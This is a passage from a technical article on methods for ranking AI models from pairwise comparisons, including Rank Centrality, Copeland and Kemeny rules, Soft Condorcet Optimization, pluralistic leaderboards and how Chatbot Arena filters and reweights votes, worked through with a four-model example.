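The right side adds up i's win rates, each multiplied by the opponent's score, and the sum on the left adds up i's loss rates. A model's score is therefore the sum of its win rates, weighted by its opponents' scores, divided by the sum of its loss rates.

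The equations have a unique solution with positive scores if the walker can get from any model to any other. This is also Ford's condition for finite Bradley-Terry scores. Negahban and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition: the schedule connects all the models, and in every compared pair, each model has beaten the other at least once.

### The four-model result

Each model in the running example has three opponents, so d is 3. C beats A 55% of the time, so a walker on A moves to C with probability 0.55/3, or 18.3%.

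| | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 56.7% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| from B | 20.0% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| from C | 15.0% | 23.3% | 58.3% | 3.3% |
| from D | 21.7% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 21.7% |

To find the scores, start with equal shares and apply these probabilities repeatedly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After one step | 0.283 | 0.317 | 0.292 | 0.108 |
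| After two steps | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.286 | 0.087 |
| Long run | 0.296 | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.085 |

After one step, the systems are ordered by total wins (B, C, A, D) because every opponent still has the same weight. From the second step on, opponents' scores matter, and A overtakes C. More than half of C's 175 wins came against D, and a win over D counts a quarter as much as a win over B. A won 60 verdicts against B, while C won 30.

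The final order is B, A, C, D, but the data barely separate A from C. C would have stayed above A if it had won 59 of its 100 verdicts against A instead of 55, a difference of less than one standard error. The Bradley-Terry order is just as fragile, because three more wins for A over C would have swapped the two.

### Why the walk recovers Bradley-Terry strengths

Suppose Bradley-Terry is correct and the win rates are exact, so that j beats i with probability g(j) / (g(i) + g(j)), where g is a model's strength. Then for any two models that have met,

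g(i) · P(i, j) = g(i) g(j) / (d · (g(i) + g(j))) = g(j) · P(j, i)

If the walker's time is divided among the models in proportion to their strengths, moves from i to j and from j to i are equally common. This property is called detailed balance. Each model's share of the time then stays constant, so these shares are the long-run shares, and the scores equal the strengths divided by their total. This holds for any connected schedule, however many pairs are missing.

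Every model needs the same d. An earlier random-walk method divides by each model's own number of opponents instead. The scores that satisfy detailed balance are then proportional to strength multiplied by number of opponents, so a model can raise its score just by meeting more opponents. When Negahban and colleagues tested this method in simulations, its error didn't disappear as they added verdicts.

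### How many verdicts are enough

Negahban and colleagues prove an error bound for n models whose strengths differ by at most a factor of b. The evaluator picks pairs at random, so that each model has about m opponents, and collects k verdicts on each pair. With high probability, the relative error in the scores is at most

C · b^(5/2) · √(ln n / (k·m))

where C is a constant. Four times as many verdicts per model halve the bound. The total number needed grows only slightly faster than n ln n, and with fewer random pairs than that, some models would probably have no opponents at all.

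This bound describes how the error scales, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how many verdicts to collect. For 100 models, the theorem's conditions would require each model to have more than 700 opponents, when only 99 are available. The simulations are more useful. With 400 models, about 60 opponents each and 32 verdicts per pair, Rank Centrality's error was almost identical to that of maximum likelihood, and both were close to the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimates. Rank Centrality also ran about ten times faster than maximum likelihood.

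If the evaluator doesn't pick the pairs at random, the bound also depends on how well the schedule connects the models. Suppose a second walker moves to a random opponent at each step, regardless of the results. The spectral gap, ξ, is 1 minus the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of this walk's transition matrix. It is small if the walker tends to get stuck in one part of the schedule. For a round robin of 20 models, ξ is 0.95. For two round robins of ten models linked by a single pair, it is 0.02. The error bound is proportional to 1/ξ, so this difference alone makes the bound about 50 times as large for the second schedule.

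Readers of a leaderboard often care only about which models are at the top. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, proved that Rank Centrality and Bradley-Terry with a small penalty can both identify the best K models exactly from a number of verdicts proportional to

n ln n / Δ², where Δ = (g(K) − g(K+1)) / g(1)

Here g(1) is the highest strength, g(2) the next highest, and so on. If the top strength is 1 and the models on either side of the cut have strengths of 0.80 and 0.75, Δ is 0.05. Halving that gap would quadruple the number of verdicts needed. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

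*Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) had already proved this for Rank Centrality when many pairs have been compared. Chen, Fan and colleagues extended the result to schedules with barely enough pairs to connect the models. For 100 models, ignoring constants, this lowers the required share of pairs from about 21% to about 5%. Both results assume that the pairs are chosen at random and that the range of strengths doesn't grow with the number of models.

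Two methods can both be "optimal" in this sense and still differ by a constant factor in how many verdicts they need. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, worked out the constants and found that maximum likelihood has the best possible one, while Rank Centrality needs more verdicts when the strengths vary. They explain that the two methods looked equally good in the earlier top-K experiment because it used only two levels of strength, a special case in which the constants are the same. In their simulations with more varied strengths, maximum likelihood always did better, usually by a clear margin.

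The difference comes from how each method weights its errors. On a balanced schedule, a Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's prediction errors (observed win rate minus predicted win rate) add up to zero. Rearranging the walk's equation gives almost the same condition:

Σ over j of (π(i) + π(j)) · (r(i, j) − π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))) = 0

Rank Centrality multiplies each error by the sum of the two systems' scores. For A, an error against B has a weight of 0.64 and an error against D a weight of 0.38. This weighting wastes some information if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. If the model is wrong, the weighting determines which results the scores fit best, with results against strong opponents counting for more.

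### What the guarantees leave out when data are cyclic

All these guarantees assume the verdicts come from a Bradley-Terry model. With cyclic data, there are no true strengths to recover. The walk still converges to a set of scores, and more verdicts make them more precise, but the theorems no longer guarantee that the order is right.

In a round robin, the order is still correct under a weaker assumption, strong transitivity, which means that a model that beats another does at least as well against every opponent. Its weighted wins are therefore at least as large and its losses no larger, so it can't rank below the other. But *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) points out that even this assumption may be too strict for real data such as sports results, because it allows few wins by low-ranked players over high-ranked ones.

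When the condition fails, the walk can rank a Condorcet winner second. If A had beaten C 55-45 in the running example, B would still have come first, by 0.339 to 0.329. Bradley-Terry would also have ranked B first.

The long-run shares don't show whether the data contain a cycle, but the moves between models do. With the actual results, these are the expected numbers of moves in 1,000 steps:

| Pair | Moves towards the winner | Moves back |
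|---|---|---|
| A and C | 54 to C | 41 to A |
| C and B | 64 to B | 34 to C |
| B and A | 69 to A | 40 to B |

The walker circulates from A to C to B and back to A. Under Bradley-Terry, the two numbers in each row would be equal. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove the converse, that if the moves balance on every pair, the win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model.

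Makur and Singh turn this into a test of fit by estimating the squared imbalance on each pair and adding up the results. The test needs at least two verdicts per pair. In a round robin of n models with k verdicts per pair, the smallest departure from Bradley-Terry it can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), and no test can improve on that rate. The test can therefore check the Bradley-Terry assumption on a leaderboard with many models, even with few verdicts per pair. However, like HodgeRank's remainder, an imbalance may come from soft intransitivity instead of a hard cycle.

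Makur and Singh also show that a departure from Bradley-Terry of order 1/√n is enough to make a ranking based on that model disagree with the Borda count. On a balanced schedule, the maximum-likelihood fit can't disagree with the Borda count, but the random walk can, as the swap of A and C shows.

### Uneven schedules

The basic method uses win rates, so extra verdicts on a pair don't give it more weight. If A and B had 1,000 verdicts and the same 60% win rate, the order would still be B, A, C, D, whereas the Bradley-Terry order would change to A, C, B, D. The drawback, as with the least-squares fit that counts each pair once, is that pairs with few verdicts get full weight.

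Missing pairs can still change the order. If B and C had never been compared, Rank Centrality would rank the systems C, A, B, D, because the data would lack C's worst result. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a missing pair only adds noise.

An evaluator can also give each pair a weight, multiplying the probabilities of moving in both directions by the same number. Detailed balance still holds, so under Bradley-Terry the exact scores don't change. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) uses such weights to correct for uneven comparison schedules. It considers data collection that starts with one set of items and adds others later, as a leaderboard does when new models come out. The original items are then compared with each other more often than with the new ones. These extra comparisons can shrink the spectral gap and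 make the scores less accurate.

Their method sets the weights using only the schedule of comparisons, not the results, and reduces the influence of overrepresented pairs. In simulations with up to 135 items in three unevenly connected groups, it kept the gap roughly constant and reduced the largest error, especially with more items. It was largely unnecessary when the pairs were chosen at random.

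When the data don't fit Bradley-Terry, however, the weights affect both the noise and the ranking. In the example with 1,000 A-B verdicts, weighting each pair by its number of verdicts gives the order A, C, B, D, the same as the Bradley-Terry fit.

### Undefeated models and small samples

Once the walker reaches a model that has never lost, it stays there. If a new model, E, joined the running example and won a single verdict against D, E would get a score of 1 and every other model would get 0. If two models are undefeated, the scores depend on where the walk starts. A model that has never won gets a score of 0.

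Negahban and colleagues fix this by adding ε imaginary wins to each side of a pair, and suggest ε = 1 as a default. E's win rate against D becomes 2/3 instead of 1. E's score is then twice D's, which puts E fourth, below C.

Small samples cause a similar problem even when no model is undefeated. Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season, after removing four who had finished last in every race they entered. Without imaginary wins, the top two were P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett, who had each entered only one of the 36 races. With ε = 3, they fell to 11th and 12th, behind drivers who had entered many more races.

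International cricket results from 2012 show how much the choice of ε can matter. England and Scotland had each won 60% of their matches, but England had played 60 and Scotland only 15. Without imaginary wins, Rank Centrality put England third and Scotland twelfth of 16 teams. With ε = 1, it put England first and Scotland seventh, as did a penalised Bradley-Terry fit. An evaluator with few verdicts per pair should therefore report how the order changes with ε.

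### Use on language models

Results for language models are scarce. *JointRank* (2025) and *Can LLMs Rank?* cite Rank Centrality as earlier work on ranking from pairs. In the closest published comparison, by Daynauth and colleagues, a random-walk method preserved fewer pairwise orders than Bradley-Terry on Chatbot Arena data. This is weak evidence against Rank Centrality, because random-walk methods with different transition probabilities can give quite different scores on a comparison schedule as uneven as Chatbot Arena's.

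## Ranking by head-to-head wins: Copeland and Kemeny

Bradley-Terry, HodgeRank and Rank Centrality all give a model more credit for a larger win. Copeland and Kemeny, two rules from voting theory, instead start from who won each pair. A model's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats, plus half a point for each opponent it ties with. The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. If there is a Condorcet winner, both rules rank it first, which the other three methods don't guarantee.

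### Both rules on the four models

In the running example, A, B and C each have a Copeland score of 2 and D has 0, so Copeland leaves the top three tied.

Some versions subtract losses from wins, as *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) does when it ranks language models. In the running example, A, B and C then score 1 each and D scores −3. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) uses such scores to check a language model that judges texts in pairs. If the judge made no errors, the scores of N texts would be N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to −(N − 1), and the distance from that sequence helps to estimate the judge's error rate. For four models the sequence is 3, 1, −1, −3, which is far from the scores in the running example. However, a real cycle also brings scores closer together, as errors do.

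Kemeny has to break the cycle. These are the six orders with D last:

| Order | Majorities it overrules | Contradicted verdicts, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A (55-45) | 190 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B (60-40) | 200 |
| B, A, C, D | A over B, C over A | 210 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C (70-30) | 220 |
| A, C, B, D | B over C, C over A | 230 |
| C, B, A, D | A over B, B over C | 240 |

Across all pairs, 180 verdicts went against the majority, so every order contradicts at least that many. Contradicting a majority instead adds its margin to that number. Any order must contradict at least one of the three majorities in the cycle, and contradicting C's win over A adds the least, 10 verdicts. Kemeny therefore ranks the models A, B, C, D. When several cycles overlap, the Kemeny order contradicts the set of majorities with the smallest total margin whose removal leaves no cycle.

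The Bradley-Terry order, B, C, A, D, contradicts 200 verdicts, and the Rank Centrality order, B, A, C, D, contradicts 210.

### A Condorcet winner in second place

If we again change one result, so that A beats C 55-45, A becomes a Condorcet winner. Its Copeland score is 3, and the Kemeny ranking A, B, C, D agrees with every majority. But B has 190 wins to A's 180, so Bradley-Terry still ranks B first, with scores of 246 for B, 227 for A, 199 for C and 0 for D. It gives B a 53% chance of beating A, although A won 60 of their 100 verdicts.

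B leads only because it beat D 80-20, while A beat D 65-35. Without D, A would have 115 wins to B's 110, and Bradley-Terry would rank A first. This is a good argument for using majorities, since a choice between A and B shouldn't depend on how thoroughly each beats a model that nobody would choose.

Near-copies of a model can distort scores in a similar way. In a 2023 example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because most of the results it fits now involve B.

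Copeland and Kemeny are also vulnerable to copies of a model. Suppose the original cycle gains a second version of C that ties with the first and has the same results against everyone else. B now beats three models and has the highest Copeland score. Under Kemeny, putting A first now means overruling two 55-45 results, whose combined margin equals that of A's 60-40 win over B. A third version of C would put B first. This matters for AI leaderboards because developers often enter several variants of one model.

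A related rule, ranked pairs, handles this case better. It accepts majorities from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it skips A's loss to each version of C, so A stays first however many versions of C there are.

There are also good arguments for using margins. In the changed example, B wins 63% of its verdicts and A wins 60%, so B's answer is more likely than A's to beat one from a randomly chosen rival. A's status as the system that beats every other also depends on a 55-45 result, which is only one standard error from an even split.

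*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives another case, with five voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival 3-2, but Elo ranks A first because A wins seven of the 15 pairwise comparisons and C wins six. The paper presents this as a failure of Elo, but A is a defensible choice because every voter ranks A first or second, while two of the five rank C last.

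Majority rules can also rank one system first in each of two batches of data but a different system first when the batches are combined. Suppose a second batch of 100 verdicts per pair has A beating B 51-49, A beating C 51-49 and C beating B 80-20, with D losing to everyone. Kemeny ranks A first in both batches. But in the combined data, C beats A 104-96 and B 110-90, so Kemeny ranks C first. This can't happen with Bradley-Terry on balanced batches, because it then ranks systems by total wins, which add across batches. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no voting rule without randomness can both guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner and always keep a winner that two separate groups of voters agree on when the groups are combined.

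Neither Copeland nor Kemeny predicts how often one model will beat another. Someone deciding whether a better model is worth twice the price needs that estimate, and would have to get it from the win rates or by also fitting a score model.

### Kemeny as maximum likelihood

Kemeny also has a statistical justification. Condorcet assumed that there is a true order and that each verdict independently agrees with it with the same probability p, above one half. If an order contradicts d of the 600 verdicts, the probability of the data under that order is

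p^(600 − d) · (1 − p)^d

For any p above one half, this likelihood is largest when d is smallest, so the Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true order. When each voter gives a complete ranking, the corresponding model is the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the true order.

For the order A, B, C, D, the best estimate of p is 410/600, or 68%. At that value, the data are about 2,200 times as likely under A, B, C, D as under B, C, A, D. This ratio greatly overstates the evidence, because the noise model treats every pair as equally easy to judge. It uses the same p for a narrow contest such as A against C as for C against D, where 90% of the verdicts agree. If p were 55%, the ratio would be only about 7.

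The likelihood-ratio test used earlier gives a statistic of 60 with five degrees of freedom for Condorcet's model, and 38 with three degrees of freedom for Bradley-Terry. Both models fit badly, and Condorcet's fits worse. Agreement with head-to-head majorities is therefore a better reason to choose Kemeny than its ranking's likelihood under Condorcet's model.

### Computing the ranking

Computing Copeland scores takes only one pass through the table of results. For Kemeny, checking every order is practical only for short lists, since four models have 24 possible orders, ten have 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large data set.

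For small fields, evaluators can find the exact answer with integer programming. Let x(i, j) be 1 if the ranking puts i above j and 0 otherwise, and let w(j, i) be the number of verdicts that j won against i. The program minimises

Σ over ordered pairs of w(j, i) · x(i, j)

subject to two conditions:

- x(i, j) + x(j, i) = 1 for every pair, so one model is above the other.
- x(i, j) + x(j, k) + x(k, i) ≤ 2 for every three models, in both directions, so the order contains no cycle.

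Twenty models require 190 yes-or-no choices and 2,280 cycle conditions, and a hundred models require 4,950 choices and 323,400 conditions. However, a solver can start without the cycle conditions and add only those that its current answer violates.

Finding the Kemeny ranking often requires checking fewer orders than there are in total. If every model in one group beats every model outside it, the Kemeny ranking puts the whole group on top, and the evaluator can order the two groups separately. In the running example, this puts D last and leaves six orders to check. The search remains hard when a large group of models is linked by cycles.

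For larger sets of models, a common approximation starts from a reasonable order, such as ranking by total wins, and moves models as long as each move reduces the number of contradicted verdicts. A search that only swaps neighbours can miss the best order. For example, the order B, C, A, D contradicts 200 verdicts, and swapping any two neighbours increases that number, but moving A directly to the top gives the best order, which contradicts 190.

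### Near-even pairs, ties and missing pairs

Copeland counts a one-verdict lead as a full win. The table varies only the result between A and C:

| A against C | Copeland scores of A, B, C, D | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 51-49 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 50-50 | 2.5, 2, 1.5, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 49-51 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 45-55 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 39-61 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | B, C, A, D |

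If two verdicts out of 100 change, A goes from being the sole Copeland winner to being one of three tied models. Kemeny is more stable here because it minimizes total disagreement with the verdicts, and overruling a majority with a tiny margin adds little to that total. Its order changes only when C's margin over A exceeds A's margin over B.

One remedy for Copeland is to count a win only when the lead is larger than chance would easily explain, and score other pairs as ties. If the cutoff is two standard errors, A's 60-40 win over B just counts and C's 55-45 win over A doesn't, so A comes first with 2.5 points. But weak evidence of a difference then counts as evidence of equality, and the ranking can depend on the cutoff.

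Tied verdicts can be counted as half a win for each model or left out. Neither choice changes which model leads a pair or by how many verdicts, so the Copeland and Kemeny rankings are the same.

Missing pairs cause more trouble. If B and C had never met, A and C would have Copeland scores of 2, but B would have only 1 because it could not earn a win over C. Dividing by the number of opponents helps, but a model that met only weak opponents would still score too high. Kemeny can leave the pair out, and *LLMs Judge Themselves* notes that it can therefore use partial rankings. The order would then be C, A, B, D. This agrees with every observed majority, but it puts C above B even though B would beat C 70-30 if they met.

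The match schedule also affects Kemeny when it counts verdicts. If A and C had 1,000 verdicts at the same win rate, C's margin over A would grow from 10 to 100. A's win over B would then have a smaller margin than C's win over A, so Kemeny would overrule A's win over B, and the order would become B, C, A, D. Using win rates instead of counts avoids this, but again gives pairs with few verdicts full weight. Copeland ignores the number of verdicts.

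### Voting-as-evaluation

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues proposed voting-as-evaluation, a general framework for ranking AI systems with voting rules. Each task, game or human comparison counts as a voter. For benchmarks, the framework uses only the order of the models on each task, so the evaluator doesn't have to put a game score and an exam result on a common scale.

They compared nine rules, including these:

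| Rule | Ranks a Condorcet winner first | Resists near-copies | Keeps a winner that two groups agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximal lotteries, the rule they prefer, avoids the conflict between majorities and combined data by returning probabilities instead of a single winner. It finds a mix of models that no other mix beats by a positive expected margin. In the running example, the probabilities are 57% for A, 14% for B, 29% for C and zero for D. To get a ranking, they remove the models with positive probability and repeat the calculation on the rest. This puts A, B and C on one level and D below them, which represents a three-way cycle more accurately than a strict order does. However, the probabilities don't measure quality. B gets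 the lowest of the three despite having the most wins, because C, the model it beats most heavily, has only a narrow win within the cycle.

The voting rules also ranked 20 models using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 beat all 19 others, Claude-v1 beat 18, Claude-instant-v1 17, Guanaco-33B 16 and GPT-3.5-turbo 15, so the order of the top five was clear. The rankings mostly matched the Elo ratings.

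Maximal lotteries did show a cycle near the bottom. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-Snoozy by two, and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two. Chance could easily explain a two-vote lead, so the data don't establish a real cycle, though Lanctot and colleagues present it as a finding that the other rules don't show.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models that each attempted 120 maths problems 80 times. Depending on the benchmark, 19 to 34 methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy. This result doesn't show how Copeland and Kemeny handle contradictory verdicts, because the majorities in the paper's pairwise data can't form a cycle. A model beats another on an attempt if it solves the problem and the other doesn't, so the difference between two models' wins against each other always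 equals the difference between their numbers of correct answers. Copeland and Kemeny therefore have to agree with accuracy, apart from ties.

A harder test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players. The 2023 study ranked the players from most of the games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each remaining game finished in the opposite order to their ranking. Copeland made fewer errors than Elo. For the 2025 study, Lanctot and colleagues changed the split so that every player in the test games also appeared in the training games, and the two methods tied at 8.34 errors per game. Copeland's advantage in prediction is therefore not well established.

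### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The 2025 study introduced Soft Condorcet Optimization, which approximates Kemeny by giving each model a rating. The number of contradicted verdicts jumps whenever two models change places and stays constant otherwise, so a computer can't improve the ratings by following its slope. The method replaces each jump with a smooth curve. If a has beaten b in N(a, b) verdicts and θ(a) is a's rating, the loss to minimise is

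Σ over ordered pairs of N(a, b) · logistic( (θ(b) − θ(a)) / τ )

A verdict for a over b adds almost 0 to the total if a's rating is far above b's, one half if the ratings are equal, and almost 1 if a's rating is far below b's. A smaller τ makes the curve steeper and brings the total closer to the number of contradicted verdicts.

The formula resembles Bradley-Terry's but penalises upsets differently. With τ = 1, the penalty is 0.95 when a model beats one rated 3 points higher and 0.998 when it beats one rated 6 points higher. A Bradley-Terry fit minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, so its penalties for the same wins are about 3 and 6. A few surprising results can therefore shift Bradley-Terry scores much more than scores fitted with this formula.

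Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner has the highest allowed rating wherever the loss is at its minimum. The part of the loss that depends on a model c is, apart from a constant,

Σ over b of (N(c, b) − N(b, c)) · logistic( (θ(b) − θ(c)) / τ )

If c beats every other model, every margin in this sum is positive. Raising c's rating then lowers every term, so the loss keeps falling until c reaches the upper limit. In the changed example, this pushes A to the top regardless of B's margin over D.

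The guarantee allows other models to share the maximum rating, and it doesn't cover the order further down. The loss can also have several low points, so gradient descent, the usual method of following the slope downhill, may stop at one that isn't the lowest. The paper tests a second loss that doesn't have this problem, but minimizing it can rank a Condorcet winner below another candidate, as in the five-voter example.

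To see how close the method comes to Kemeny, they calculated exact Kemeny rankings for 865 data sets with up to ten alternatives from PrefLib, a public library of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. The average share of pairs that the two methods ordered differently ranged from 0 to 0.043, depending on the number of alternatives. The highest figure was for six alternatives, and it equals about two-thirds of one pair out of 15. In a larger collection of 12,680 data sets, when there was a Condorcet winner, gradient descent ranked it first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases with more.

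They also simulated tournaments of 20 players to test the method with missing pairs. When 59% or more of the pairs had never met, its rankings were closer to the true order than those of Elo and several voting rules, whether opponents were random or similar in skill. With more complete data and opponents of similar skill, ranked pairs did about as well. Elo was close behind with random opponents but did worse when opponents were similar in skill, as is also common on Chatbot Arena.

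However, the simulated results were much less noisy than verdicts on language models. Skill had a standard deviation of 30 points and luck in a single game had a standard deviation of 5, so a player 30 points better than another would almost never finish behind. Many verdicts on language models are closer to 60-40, and the simulation doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with that much noise.

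On the noisy and extremely sparse Diplomacy data, the method made 8.10 errors per game, a modest improvement on the 8.34 for Elo and Copeland. The variant with the second loss, which lacks the Condorcet guarantee, did slightly better, with 8.05. Guessing would give 10.5.

### Pluralistic Leaderboards

A ranking that follows the majority can leave a large minority with no model it likes near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f, which 60% of users rank in alphabetical order and 40% rank in reverse. Every pairwise result is 60-40, and Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f. If users try only the top three, 40% of them see only the three models they like least.

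They then construct a second population with the same pairwise results, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three now suits everybody. Bradley-Terry, Copeland and Kemeny each give the same ranking for both populations, because they use only the pooled verdicts on each pair. The evaluator needs several verdicts from the same user to tell the populations apart.

Their condition for a fair list is local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k. A ranking must meet this condition for every k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than the allowed third, so the top three are not locally stable.

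The method builds a stable list by finding a small group of models that suits many users, then setting those users aside and choosing more models for the rest. One version repeats this process for lists of increasing size and joins the lists into a ranking, while a simpler version adds one model at a time.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for lists of ordinary length. For a single list of k models, it ensures that at most about 16/k of users all prefer the same excluded model. For a full ranking, the limit is about 64/k at best, which is above 100% for any k below 64. The case for using the method on a top-ten list therefore depends on experiments.

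Haghtalab and colleagues tested it on a simulated population based on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 leading models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then gave each simulated user a random variation on one category's ranking. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five. With more variation it did so only for the top five, and with the most variation it never did. Both versions of the new method were locally stable for every top-k set.

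The category rankings suggest why. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories, which made up 30% of users, but only sixth overall. That share is below the limit of a third for a top three, but above the limits of a quarter for a top four and a fifth for a top five. The practical harm seems small, because the second choice in each category was one of the overall top two, and in one category it was the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

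The new method also needs more comparisons from each user. In one run, the version with the guarantee sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 comparisons per user and a maximum of 95. The simpler version sampled 74,150 users, with a median of five and a maximum of 45. In theory, the number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

The method also must choose each user's next pair based on earlier answers, so LMArena couldn't apply it to votes it has already collected. It assumes that each user has one fixed ranking and never contradicts it. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can vary with the prompt and with chance differences in a model's output.

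## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena started in April 2023 at LMSYS, a research organisation. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its main text leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1527, and the fifteenth model had 1493. On the 400-point scale, this 34-point gap means the first model should beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time, so small changes in how Arena processes votes can reorder the top of the table.

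### From a battle to a counted vote

Arena calls each blind comparison a battle. Voters who can't decide after one answer can continue the conversation before voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that set out the method, reports that about 240,000 votes had come from 90,000 people by January 2024, and that 77% of the conversations were in English.

The paper also proposed choosing each pair of models with probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. In simulations, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. The current policy, *Arena's Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and requires at least 1,000 votes before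 a model is listed.

Some votes now come from ordinary chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of its direct-chat sessions into battles since March 2026, and it began counting those votes on 12 May. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

Before fitting any scores, Arena filters the votes in several ways:

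- It counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of votes for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes.
- A language model flags conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for instance by asking its name. These make up less than 4% of votes.
- Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

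The changelog gives no formula for the last filter, but Chiang and colleagues described a test of this kind in 2024. Code a vote as 1 if the second model in a pair wins and 0 if the first does. Each new vote then gets the value

p = (1 + earlier votes on the pair that are at least as high) / (1 + all earlier votes on the pair)

In the running example, D won 10 of its 100 verdicts against C. If D is the second model, a new vote for D gets p = 11/101, or 0.11. The test adds up −2 ln p over a person's votes and flags the person if the total is too large to be chance. Chiang and colleagues tried it on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 anomalous users. One reason may be that a vote for the first model always gets p = 1, however surprising it is.

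Chiang and colleagues also had experts relabel battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The experts agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

### From Elo to a score that tolerates cycles

Arena first published Elo ratings, which it updated after each vote. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because these are better suited to statistical estimation. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) shows that a score fitted to all the votes together converges to the true value, if one exists, while the running Elo score does not.

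The win rates may not fit any one set of Bradley-Terry scores, in which case a model has no true score. Chiang and colleagues therefore define the scores without assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. The scores are the values that would minimise the average of −ln(probability the formula gives to the actual result) over an unlimited number of votes, with every pair of models equally common. These values exist even if preferences are cyclic. The paper also includes a nonparametric extension for data that don't follow the formula.

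When every pair of models is compared equally often, the scores rank models by average win rate. A high rank then means that a model does well against an opponent drawn at random from the list, even when the data contain a cycle. But a model can still lose head-to-head against one ranked below it. In the running example, A beats B 60-40 but ranks below B, and more votes at the same win rates wouldn't change that.

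### Reweighting the battles

Real battles are not spread evenly over the pairs. New models have had little time to collect votes, and retired ones can't collect any more. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability of drawing its pair:

minimise Σ over votes of loss(vote) / P(pair)

In July 2025, Arena introduced what it calls an improved version, which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Applying these weights pair by pair undoes the earlier reversal, in which collecting 1,000 verdicts on A and B dropped B from first to third. Each of those verdicts now counts a tenth as much as a verdict on another pair, and the order returns to B, C, A, D.

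The correction makes the scores noisier because a few votes on a rarely seen pair can have a lot of influence. Arena reports that this widened the confidence intervals and left more models tied. The leaderboard's 427 models make 90,951 pairs, which average only about 100 votes each, roughly the same as in the running example.

Reweighting can only rebalance existing votes, so it can't supply results for two models that were never compared. As the four-model example showed, a missing pair can change the order when the data are cyclic. Arena's policy is therefore too strong in stating that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena chooses.

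### Style, position and organisation

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, so Arena adds such features to the regression. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that produces the leaderboards, implements the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features like these. With the two terms that Arena added in May 2026, the probability that the left-hand model i beats the right-hand model j is

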